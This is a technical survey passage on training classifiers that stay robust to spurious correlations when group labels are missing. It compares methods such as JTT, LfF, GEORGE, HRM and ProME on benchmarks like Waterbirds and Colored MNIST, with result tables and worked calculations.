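| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
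| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT improved on ERM by 16.2 points on average and closed 75% of the gap to Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method on each dataset, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

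The 75% figure is an average, and results varied widely by dataset. By calculation, JTT closed 95% of the gap on CivilComments but only 48% on MultiNLI. The contents of the error sets help explain the difference.

### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues examined the error sets using the training group labels they had withheld from JTT. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. They also report each group's enrichment, its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, using the tuned λ of 100.

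| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Estimated images in error set | Estimated share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 2.40 | 136 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 0.02 | 4 | 13% |

About half of the error set thus consists of waterbirds on water, where the background correctly predicts the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model misclassifies these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Upweighting the error set still removes most of the correlation between background and label. In the original data, waterbirds make up about 85% of the images with a water background and 2% of those with a land background. After upweighting, these shares are an estimated 67% and 56% by weight.

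Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. By the same estimate, waterbirds would have only 13% of the weight among water backgrounds and 56% among land backgrounds after the removal. This would reverse the correlation, which may account for part of the drop. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. On this dataset, the number of images from each group seems to matter much more than which particular images the model misclassified.

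Upweighting exactly the conflicting images also did worse than upweighting JTT's error set. When Liu and colleagues used the true annotations to do this, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. This leaves the classes unbalanced, and on CelebA it also upweights the many non-blond women, a group on which ERM already scored 95.1%. JTT's error set for CelebA overrepresented both blond men and blond women, with enrichments of 10.44 and 5.42. Much of the error set's benefit therefore appears to come from balancing the labels.

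On CivilComments, JTT mainly upweighted toxic comments, regardless of the identity they mentioned. Toxic comments about every identity had an enrichment of about 8.5, while non-toxic ones had at most 0.09. By these figures, the error set contained about 97% of the toxic comments but no more than about 1% of the non-toxic ones in any identity group. A reference model that labelled almost everything non-toxic, much like the constant classifier that EIIL's tuning selected, would produce this pattern.

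The MultiNLI error set was the least selective. It contained about 30% of the training data, and the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, made up only 2.2% of the error set. JTT's tuned λ was 6 on this dataset, compared with 100 on Waterbirds.

### Weights that change during training

JTT computes its error set once. An older approach recomputes at every step which examples the current model finds hardest. CVaR DRO, named after a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data:

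minimize over f: the largest Σᵢ qᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the weights qᵢ sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αN)

The cap on each weight spreads the total over at least αN examples. The maximum covers every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, so the average loss of any such group cannot exceed the objective. This protects these groups even when they are unlabeled. But the worst fraction can also mix hard examples from many groups, and then the method optimizes for a subset that matches no real group.

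In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) made the method practical for large datasets by applying the formula to each small batch. This underestimates the full objective, but in their experiments the error was negligible even with batches of 10. Their guarantees assume a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. A very small α makes training depend on very few examples. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues found that α = 0.00852 worked best with batches of 128 images, which gives the image with the highest loss in each batch about 92% of the weight.

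Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO upweighted on Waterbirds. The worst group's share of these examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and at some points CVaR DRO upweighted only about 20% of that group. JTT upweighted nearly 90% of the group throughout. They then modified JTT to replace the error set with the final model's current errors every K epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% for K = 10 and 72.1% for K = 20, but 86.8% for K = 30 and 88.6% for K = 50.

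Just Train Twice concludes from these results that keeping the error set fixed appears critical, but the last two results match or beat standard JTT's 86.7%. A safer conclusion is that frequent updates do harm. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that an example loses its extra weight as soon as the model gets it right, which lets the model rely on the background again.

ARL, the fairness method that Creager and colleagues compared with EIIL, also changes its weights during training, but leaves the choice to its adversary. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, have the adversary read an example's input and label and output a score a between 0 and 1, which determines the weight:

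λᵢ = 1 + n · aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary computes its score from the input and label, so it can single out only errors that follow a pattern it can represent, whereas CVaR DRO can select any set of hard examples. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the paper's experiments, and the paper warns that a more flexible one may overfit to outliers.

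Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They tuned for overall AUC without using group labels. On the Adult census data, the lowest AUC of any demographic group rose from 0.867 under ERM to 0.881 under ARL, and on law school data it rose from 0.790 to 0.798. On the COMPAS data about repeat offending, it fell from 0.674 to 0.658. A linear model predicted race from the other features and the label with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% and 94% on the other two datasets, so the adversary may have had less information about group membership. On Adult, ARL gave high weights to all examples of the rarer high-income class, including those the classifier got right, so part of its effect was label balancing, as with JTT.

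LfF trains two networks side by side, one biased and one debiased. To make the first rely on easy features, Nam and colleagues give it the generalized cross-entropy loss

GCE(p, y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q

where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy (CE), or −log p_y. The gradient of GCE is the gradient of CE multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example that the network predicts with 90% confidence keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with 1% confidence keeps only 10%. The biased network therefore keeps learning from examples it already fits and largely ignores those that contradict it.

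The debiased network minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

W = CE(biased) / ( CE(biased) + CE(debiased) )

LfF gives an image a weight of 0.75 if its loss is 3 under the biased network and 1 under the debiased one. When the debiased network learns the image and its loss falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.97. CVaR DRO would instead drop the image from the worst fraction. LfF's weights change, but they still depend on a network that is meant to stay biased.

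In Nam and colleagues' ablation, LfF's gain depended on the first network's bias. On their Colored MNIST test, LfF scored 74.0%, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training. The score fell to 49.9% when the first network used ordinary cross-entropy instead. That network had partly learned the digits, so the conflicting images no longer stood out by their loss. JTT trains its reference model with an ordinary loss but uses early stopping and regularization to keep it biased.

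Nam and colleagues present *Learning from Failure* (LfF, 2020) as a method that needs no expensive supervision about the bias. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that it still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to know that the quickly learned feature is the unwanted one. If the task were to classify colour instead of digits, the digit would be the unwanted feature. The reviewer added that design choices made on benchmarks with known biases bring in further knowledge. Nam and colleagues concede part of this in the published paper, where they describe the requirement as "a yes/no type of knowledge" about whether the dataset's bias follows the observed pattern. This takes much less work than labelling every image, but someone still has to judge what the network will learn first.

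A single biased network can also make accidental errors. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* replaces it with an ensemble whose members are trained on different random resamples of the data. An example gets a large weight if most members misclassify it. The ensemble also learns from the main classifier during training.

### Contrasting pairs and reusing the first model

Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the reference model's predictions to choose pairs of examples. As *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, a positive pair has the same label but different predictions, and a negative pair has different labels but the same prediction. A contrastive loss then trains the second model to represent the examples in a positive pair similarly and those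 in a negative pair differently.

Suppose the reference model on Waterbirds uses only the background. A waterbird on land and a waterbird on water form a positive pair, so the second model learns to ignore the difference in background. A waterbird on water and a landbird on water form a negative pair, so it has to represent the difference between the birds. JTT only changes how often each image counts, while CnC also specifies which images the network should treat as alike. But CnC takes about ten times as long to train as ERM on several datasets, and its reference model needs careful regularization.

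Qiu and colleagues avoid that regularization in their own method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR). They train the reference model to convergence on 80% of the training data and examine its predictions on the other 20%. A network that has memorized its own training images will still do badly on unfamiliar images from rare groups. AFR then freezes the network except for its last layer and retrains that layer on the held-out 20%, with weights

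μᵢ ∝ exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ) / n_y

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the reference model gives to the correct label, n_y is the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ sets how much low confidence raises the weight. A penalty also keeps the new last layer close to the old one. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ᵢ near 0 weighs about 81 times as much as one of the same class with p̂ᵢ near 1, which is close to JTT's λ of 100 on Waterbirds. At that setting, the four Waterbirds groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Dividing by n_y balances the labels directly, whereas JTT balanced them by upweighting the examples its first model got wrong.

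Retraining the last layer often takes less than a minute, but it works only if the frozen network already represents the bird's shape. AFR takes this assumption from deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data. AFR still needs group-labelled validation data to choose its settings.

### Where the approach stands in 2026

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) keeps AFR's held-out data and its weights, apart from the division by class size, but restricts the correction further. Its method, MARLA, computes the weighted covariance of the frozen network's features and finds the k directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most. It then learns an adjustment to the network's output that can use only those k directions. Retraining the whole last layer instead lowered worst-group accuracy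 from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

They also tested the method without group labels even in the validation data, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class. The table shows worst-group accuracy from their results and from published figures for older methods.

| Method | Validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
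|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | groups | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CnC | groups | 88.5% | 88.8% | not reported | 68.9% |
| AFR | groups | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MARLA | groups | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| ERM | classes only | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| JTT | classes only | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| MARLA | classes only | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% |

With group-labelled validation data, no method performs best on all four datasets, and the gains since JTT are mostly a few points. Without such data, JTT did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, while MARLA's performance dropped only slightly. MARLA's 82.8% on CelebA is stronger evidence than its Waterbirds result, which benefits from the balanced backgrounds of the validation images.

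Upweighting errors did much more harm on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome. ERM reached 93.3% on the worst group of patients, while JTT and AFR without group labels fell to 67.2% and 52.7%. MARLA scored 94.2%, which is within the noise of ERM's result. Its advantage was clearer on the MIMIC-IV hospital records, where it scored 78.2% and ERM scored 72.1%.

AFR also scored below ERM on CivilComments when the validation set was only partly labelled. Gourabathina and colleagues tuned each method with labels for a single identity, then measured accuracy over all identities. AFR scored about 38% whether the labelled identity was Black, LGBTQ or Muslim, compared with 48% for ERM, 58% for JTT and 65% to 67% for MARLA. ERM's score here is 15 points lower than in the table above, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy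 in six of the nine experiments with partial labels, but not on CheXpert.

MARLA still assumes that low confidence in the correct label indicates a neglected group. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can also come from wrong labels or poor calibration. They add that correcting the last layer cannot supply a feature the frozen network never learned.

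## Grouping examples by their features

EIIL and JTT divide the data according to a reference model's errors. Other methods cluster examples in a feature space, assuming that nearby examples share an environment. But large datasets vary in many ways, and a clustering algorithm finds the most prominent variation, whether or not it involves the spurious feature. Each method therefore needs an assumption that connects its clusters to useful environments.

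### How clustering can find the wrong variation

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 images of waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land. Half the images on each background are bright and half are dark. Two numbers describe each image: background (0 for water, 1 for land) and brightness (0 for dark, 1 for bright). The k-means algorithm divides the images into k clusters to minimize the sum of squared distances from the images to their cluster centres.

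With two clusters, k-means can split the examples by brightness or background. Brightness has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while background has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Splitting by one feature removes that feature's variance and leaves the other's, so k-means splits by brightness, which removes more variance.

| Split by | Cluster | On water | On land | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
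|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | bright | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Brightness | dark | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Background | water | 950 | 0 | 100% |
| Background | land | 0 | 50 | 0% |

A classifier that uses only the background does equally well on bright and dark images, so Group DRO has no worse-performing group to prioritize. If the landbirds divide in the same way, the background also satisfies IRM's invariance condition.

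The problem gets worse as the neglected group gets rarer, because a rare group contributes little variance. In this example, k-means would split by background only if the scale of the background coordinate were at least 2.3 times that of the brightness coordinate. The outcome thus depends on the choice of features.

### Clusters within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, take their features from the reference model. A network trained to recognise birds gains little from brightness but a lot from the background, so its features should emphasise the background. Their method, GEORGE, has four steps:

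1. Train a reference model by ERM and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each example.
2. Compress these features with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together in fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Train a new model by Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Clustering each class separately prevents the clusters from just matching the classes. It also produces groups with a single label each, like the true groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups that matter. They therefore choose the number of clusters by automatically measuring how well separated the clusters are, then split those clusters further to look for small ones.

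GEORGE assumes that each hidden group forms its own Gaussian cloud in feature space. If the algorithm has access to that space and assigns examples to clusters by probability, the resulting model's worst-group loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about 1/√n, the same rate as training with the true groups. There is also an informal argument for expecting some separation between groups. A network's predictions depend only on its features, so if it is more accurate on one group than another, the two groups' features must be distributed differently. The groups may still not form separate clouds, since they could lie at opposite ends of a single one.

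GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from mismatches between the clusters and the true groups. For the cluster that best matches each group, the table shows precision (the share of the cluster that belongs to the group) and recall (the share of the group that the cluster contains). BiT is an image network pretrained on a much larger dataset.

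| Group | Source of features | Group's share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | reference model | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | reference model | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | reference model | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 93% | 68% |

With the reference model's features, the best CelebA cluster contained most of the blond men but also about six times as many blond women. BiT features produced a much purer cluster, and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT features did worse than the reference model's on the other datasets. Sohoni and colleagues leave automating the choice between feature sources to future work, so for now someone has to choose for each dataset.

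They also used the clusters to decide when to stop training, so they didn't need group labels in the validation data. On Waterbirds, this gave the 76.2% above when they weighted the validation images to match the skewed training data. Without that weighting, the validation backgrounds are balanced, and the result was 83.3%, nearly the same as the 83.8% from using the true groups to decide when to stop.

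Clusters can also reveal a group that nobody recorded. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, about half the benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the patch-free images into a cluster of mostly biopsied lesions and a cluster of mostly unbiopsied ones. The ERM model's AUC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. Retraining on the clusters raised the AUC on biopsied lesions only to 0.876, and Group DRO with the true groups hardly changed it either. The biopsied lesions may be inherently harder to classify, in which case better groups could not help.

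### Clusters of image style

Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, pursue the other goal, accuracy in an unseen domain. They assume that an image's domain shows in its style, as with photographs and sketches. They warn that clustering a network's ordinary features would tend to group images by object. GEORGE avoids this by clustering within classes, whereas Matsuura and Harada cluster images by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's lower layers, computed over all positions in the image. These statistics describe colour and texture but not how the objects are arranged.

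The method applies k-means to the statistics after every epoch and treats the clusters as domains. A discriminator network learns to predict an image's cluster from the classifier's final features, while the classifier learns features that make this prediction fail. The features then have similar distributions in every cluster. IRM's condition instead concerns the relation between features and label.

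*Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* tests the method on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. The averages below are for AlexNet, an early image network.

| Source of the domains | Average accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.25% |
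| Clusters of ordinary layer outputs | 72.48% |
| The dataset's own domain labels | 74.08% |
| Clusters of style statistics | 74.38% |

The inferred domains worked about as well as the recorded ones, and nearly all of the gain came from the choice of features. On VLCS, whose four domains all consist of photographs, the best result was 73.88%, compared with 73.39% for ordinary training. The style assumption fits PACS much better because its creators defined the domains by style.

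Brightness directly affects the mean of a channel, so this method could easily produce the useless split in the waterbird example. Splitting by brightness might still be useful if the aim were to handle photographs from a darker location, so whether a cluster is irrelevant depends on the shift the user expects.

*What's in a Latent?* (2025) describes a method that clusters the internal features of an image diffusion model and gives the classifier the cluster information as extra input. On PACS, this method's accuracy was 3.3 points higher than ERM's, while adding the diffusion features without clustering them gained only 1.3 points.

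### Clusters of relationships

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) clusters examples by how their features relate to the label. Its opening example shows why recorded environments may be too coarse. The task is to tell cats from dogs in photographs that each have a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. A photographer named Irma signs 90% of the cat pictures in the first environment but 10% in the second. Comparing the two environments rules out the signature as a reliable cue, but not the background. Splitting each environment into the photographs that follow the background pattern and those that break it would rule out both.

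Finding such a split involves the circularity that Matymov and colleagues point out. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) handles this by alternating between inferring environments and identifying the features whose relation to the label varies. It assumes that the input's columns divide into an invariant part, which is enough to predict the label up to noise, and a variant part ψ, whose relation to the label can change arbitrarily. HRM starts with every column in ψ.

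The clustering module fits K different models of the label given ψ:

minimize over θ and q: −(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ · hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

Here hⱼ is a normal density for the label, centred on the prediction of model j, and qⱼ is the share of the data that model j accounts for. The weights q sum to one. An example then goes to environment j with probability

qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₗ qₗ hₗ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

Two examples with very different inputs can share an environment if the same relation between ψ and the label fits both. Bright and dark images would form separate clusters here only if that relation differed between them.

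The invariance module takes these environments and learns a predictor together with a mask m that selects columns:

minimize over θ and m: averageₑ Rᵉ(m ⊙ x; θ) + α · (number of columns kept) + λ · trace Varₑ(∇θ Rᵉ)

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies each column, and a mask value between 0 and 1 keeps part of that column. The last term measures how much the gradient of the loss differs between environments. It is zero when one set of parameters is optimal in all of them. HRM then sets ψ to the rejected part of the input, (1 − m) ⊙ x, and clusters again.

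EIIL's binned shortcut cannot distinguish the agreement split from the label split on Colored MNIST, but this objective would favour the agreement split. Suppose ψ contains only colour and each model makes near-perfect predictions. The agreement split has one model that follows colour, with weight 0.85, and one that predicts the opposite, with weight 0.15. Apart from a shared constant, its objective is −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 ≈ 0.42. The label split has one model for each label, both with weight 0.5, and its objective is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The agreement split has the lower objective because its clusters are unequal in size. HRM still shares a weakness with Learning to Split. In the first round, when ψ contains every column, wrongly labelled examples could form an environment because they also follow a relation of their own.

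HRM's main theorem shows that if the environments rule out every variant feature, the invariance module's optimum is the most informative invariant predictor. It also shows that, given that predictor, some split of the training data minimizes the clustering objective and rules out every variant feature. This second result assumes that the pooled training data contains examples from all possible environments, including those the model will be used in later, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to work in unseen environments. Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that such a split exists, but not that the alternation converges to it.

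The method worked well in their simulations, including some that the theorem did not cover. In one, the spurious feature became noisier across ten environments, and only the first three were available for training. In the last environment, the prediction error was 0.689 for ERM, 1.884 for EIIL, 0.392 for IRM with the recorded environments and 0.320 for HRM. A single round of HRM gave 1.430, so the alternation was essential. HRM also had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments from three real datasets. In one of these datasets, it trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and predicted the prices of newer ones. IRM received two environments defined by decade of construction, which is the kind of auxiliary variable that other methods use to infer the partition.

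### The kernel version

HRM needs each input column to be either invariant or variant. In an image, every pixel depends on both shape and colour, so a mask over pixels cannot separate them. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (KerHRM; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead represents each example by the gradient of an untrained neural network's output with respect to the network's parameters. Training a very wide network is approximately a linear regression on these gradients. KerHRM compresses the gradients to between 10 and 25 dimensions and applies the HRM procedure to the result.

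In this space, the invariance module learns a direction θ instead of a mask. KerHRM subtracts the component along θ from each example's features and clusters what remains. It also uses θ to guide the training of the actual network. The method still assumes that the invariant and variant parts can be separated, but by linear directions in the new space.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the method on a smaller Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, where a perfect shape classifier would score 80%.

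| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 10.6% |
| HRM | no | 28.2% |
| KerHRM, one round | no | 29.6% |
| IRM | yes | 46.8% |
| EIIL | no | 54.2% |
| KerHRM | no | 64.8% |

IRM scored about 20 points lower than in its original paper, which used a somewhat different dataset. Liu, Hu and colleagues chose IRM's settings using held-out training environments, and point out that the original experiment used test data for this.

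In a separate simulation with two true environments, KerHRM scored between 66.8% and 69.8% with anywhere from two to five clusters. The number of clusters apparently matters little as long as the clusters differ in how the variant features relate to the label. The experiments used a two-layer network, and the paper describes more complicated data as an unsolved problem.

### Environments from prototype margins

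All of these methods depend on features from some stage of training, and those features may no longer describe the model that the partition is meant to improve. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026), the newest method here, addresses this mismatch by drawing the environments from the same network that it goes on to train.

The network first trains by ERM for a few epochs. ProME then computes a prototype for each class, the average feature vector of its examples scaled to length one. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. For an example with label y in a two-class task, the margin is

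s = cos(features, prototype of class y) − cos(features, prototype of the other class)

Suppose a waterbird on water has a similarity of 0.9 to the waterbird prototype and 0.2 to the landbird prototype, so its margin is 0.7. A waterbird on land might have similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, for a margin of −0.3. ProME puts the half of the training set with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. Training continues with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on the difference between the two environments' losses. The standard version keeps the partition fixed after that.

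The method assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first, so that conflicting examples have low margins. Wang and colleagues prove that if this feature shifts the margin by more than the noise does, and no more than half the examples conflict with it, all the conflicting examples fall in the low-margin half. But splitting at the median also limits their share of that half. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have mismatched backgrounds, so they can make up at most about 10% of the low-margin half. They made up about 46% of JTT's error set, by the earlier estimate. Wang and colleagues report a share of 68% for the low-margin environment, but this appears to describe a displayed sample of test images, where mismatches are much more common.

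ProME also resembles the error-based methods, although it uses prototypes. Wang and colleagues show that the margin equals the classifier's output multiplied by the label's sign and a constant. The loss therefore falls as the margin rises, so splitting at that classifier's median loss would give the same two environments as ProME's split at the median margin. JTT's error set corresponds to a threshold at zero margin instead.

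After this training, ProME freezes several saved versions of the network and fits a new last layer to each, using group-labelled validation data with the groups weighted equally. It keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same data. The ablations on Waterbirds give worst-group accuracy before and after this step.

| Variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
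| Standard ProME | 78.85% | 90.34% |
| Loss in place of margin | 81.15% | 91.59% |
| No invariance penalties | 72.95% | 90.71% |
| Margins from a separate frozen model | 68.95% | 90.60% |

Before refitting, taking margins from the network being trained gained about 10 points over taking them from a separate model, which supports the paper's main idea. After refitting, the four variants are within 1.25 points of each other, and standard ProME is the lowest. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of roughly 1 to 2 points, so the final differences mean little. The margin beat the loss, 90.31% to 86.76%, in another Waterbirds comparison, but the prototypes there used group labels from the training data.

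ProME averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best of the paper's earlier methods that also fit a classifier on validation groups. The baseline results are published numbers obtained under their own protocols, so the comparison is not controlled. About three quarters of the difference comes from CivilComments, where ProME scored 78.7% and GSR 71.7%. In a shorter CivilComments experiment, refitting the classifier reduced the spread among ProME's variants from 9.98 points to 0.34, so the partition is unlikely to explain much of that gain.

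The choice among saved networks also depends on validation groups. On CelebA, refitting a single saved network gave 86.94%, while choosing the best of several gave 89.31%, or 89.87% when the candidates were random. The data used for refitting mattered far more on Waterbirds. With ProME's features held fixed, a last layer reached 92.48% when fitted to group-balanced validation data and 73.80% when fitted to group-balanced training data, which includes only 56 waterbirds on land.

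## How results change with the inferred partition

ProME refits on labelled groups, which evened out the differences between its partitions. Most methods have no such step, and the partition can change their worst-group accuracy by ten points or more and, on Colored MNIST, determines whether they work at all.

### What the reference model learned

Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. As this share rises, the digit agrees with the recorded label less often. Colour still agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time, because colours are assigned after the labels are flipped. The digit is therefore the better predictor only when fewer than 15% of labels are flipped.

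| Label noise | Result of EIIL with an ERM reference model |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | matches or beats IRM with the given environments |
| 10% to 20% | better than ERM, worse than IRM |
| Below 10% | fails, while ERM does well |

The best predictor for the pooled data uses both features, but when they disagree it follows the more reliable one. Above 15% noise, it misclassifies the images where colour is wrong, so EIIL separates the images as intended. Below 15%, it misclassifies the images where the digit is wrong. At 5% noise, one environment would contain only images where the digit matches the label and the other only images where it doesn't, while colour would match the label 85% of the time in both. By IRM's criterion, colour is then the invariant feature and the digit is spurious, so the second model learns colour and fails when the correlation reverses at test. The gradual change between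 10% and 20% presumably comes from networks that learned a mixture of the two features.

EIIL did well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model. At the standard 25% noise, it scored 68.0% with this classifier and 68.4% with an ERM reference model, no real difference, because ERM had also learned colour. The hand-coded classifier helps only where ERM would have relied on the digit, and writing it requires knowing that colour is spurious. Someone who knows that can remove the colour instead, and a network trained on grey images scored 72.6%.

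A synthetic regression gave a similar result. Creager and colleagues built reference models that mixed the invariant and spurious features in known proportions, and EIIL did well only when the spurious feature dominated the mix.

### When the reference model stops

For Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against when they stopped training the reference model. Accuracy peaked at 79% with exact early stopping and dropped to 68% without it. ERM scored 61% in the same comparison, so poor timing reduced the gain over ERM from 18 points to 7.

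The XRM paper says the drop occurs because a well-trained network classifies more than half of the worst group correctly, so splitting the data by the network's errors puts some of the conflicting images in each environment. XRM avoids this by training two networks that reinforce each other's mistakes.

Learning to Split is also sensitive to its settings. Pezeshki and colleagues reran it on Waterbirds with three early-stopping settings and three values for the share of data in the training part, keeping the Group DRO stage fixed. Worst-group accuracy varied by as much as 7 points in either direction.

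In *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Mishra and Liu (2022) obtain a more biased reference model in a different way. They infer environments once, retrain an ERM model on only the larger inferred environment, and use the new model to infer the environments again. They argue that, under mild assumptions, this captures the spurious correlation better than a single inference step, and they report better results than their baselines on synthetic and real data.

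The earlier Waterbirds example shows why this could work. If the first model misclassifies 200 of the 240 conflicting images and 100 of the others, the larger environment has 40 conflicting images out of 4,495. The background matches the bird in 99% of those images, up from 95%, so learning to recognize the bird would improve the next model's training accuracy even less.

But repeating the inference strengthens whichever feature the first model relied on most. On Colored MNIST with 5% noise, the larger environment would contain only images whose label matches the digit, and retraining on it would make the reference model rely on the digit even more. Repeating the inference can therefore correct a reference model that learned too much of the invariant feature, but not one that relied mainly on it.

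*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a fully trained model, which avoids having to choose a stopping point. The method blurs each training image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, but memorizes the images that conflict with the rule individually, which makes those predictions easy to change. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Preliminary results suggest the signal is weaker earlier in training. The method still requires choosing the amount of blur, and Kumar tested only one value.

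### Examples on the wrong side

Every inferred partition contains mistakes, and they matter more when conflicting examples are rare. Suppose 15% of examples conflict with the spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST, and the partition puts a random 20% of all examples in the wrong environment. The environment meant for conflicting examples then receives 12% of the data correctly (0.80 × 15%) and 17% by mistake (0.20 × 85%), so about 59% of its examples (17/29) agree with the spurious feature.

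The damage is limited because colour's accuracy still differs more between the inferred environments (59% and 96%) than between the dataset's own environments (80% and 90%). By EIIL's measure, the gradient for a colour classifier falls from 0.221 to 0.133, which is still three times the value for the dataset's own environments.

Random mistakes also leave the digit's relation to the label unchanged, but a reference model that has partly learned the digit makes mistakes that depend on the digit. The last row below shows an extreme case with the same number of mistakes. Every misplaced aligned image has a digit that disagrees with the label, and every misplaced conflicting image has one that agrees. The figures are calculated rather than measured.

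| Partition | Colour right in "conflicting" environment | Colour right in the other | Digit right in "conflicting" environment | Digit right in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% mistakes, random | 59% | 96% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% mistakes, related to the digit | 59% | 96% | 28% | 94% |

In the last row, the gradient is 0.148 for a digit classifier and 0.133 for a colour classifier. The digit now violates invariance slightly more than colour, so the penalty no longer favours it. A partition's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will work with IRM, which also depends on whether the errors are related to the invariant feature.

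Mistakes in the inferred partition affect upweighting differently from an invariance penalty, because upweighting pools the images again and depends only on their total weights. In Waterbirds, an image flagged by mistake is usually a correctly labelled bird on its usual background. Giving it extra weight doesn't train the network on anything false about birds, but it leaves less weight for images whose background conflicts with the label. An invariance penalty compares the environments, so it also requires the invariant feature to predict the label equally well in each. This difference matters most when the invariant feature is imperfect, as in Colored MNIST, because a feature that always gives the right label satisfies the invariance condition under any partition.

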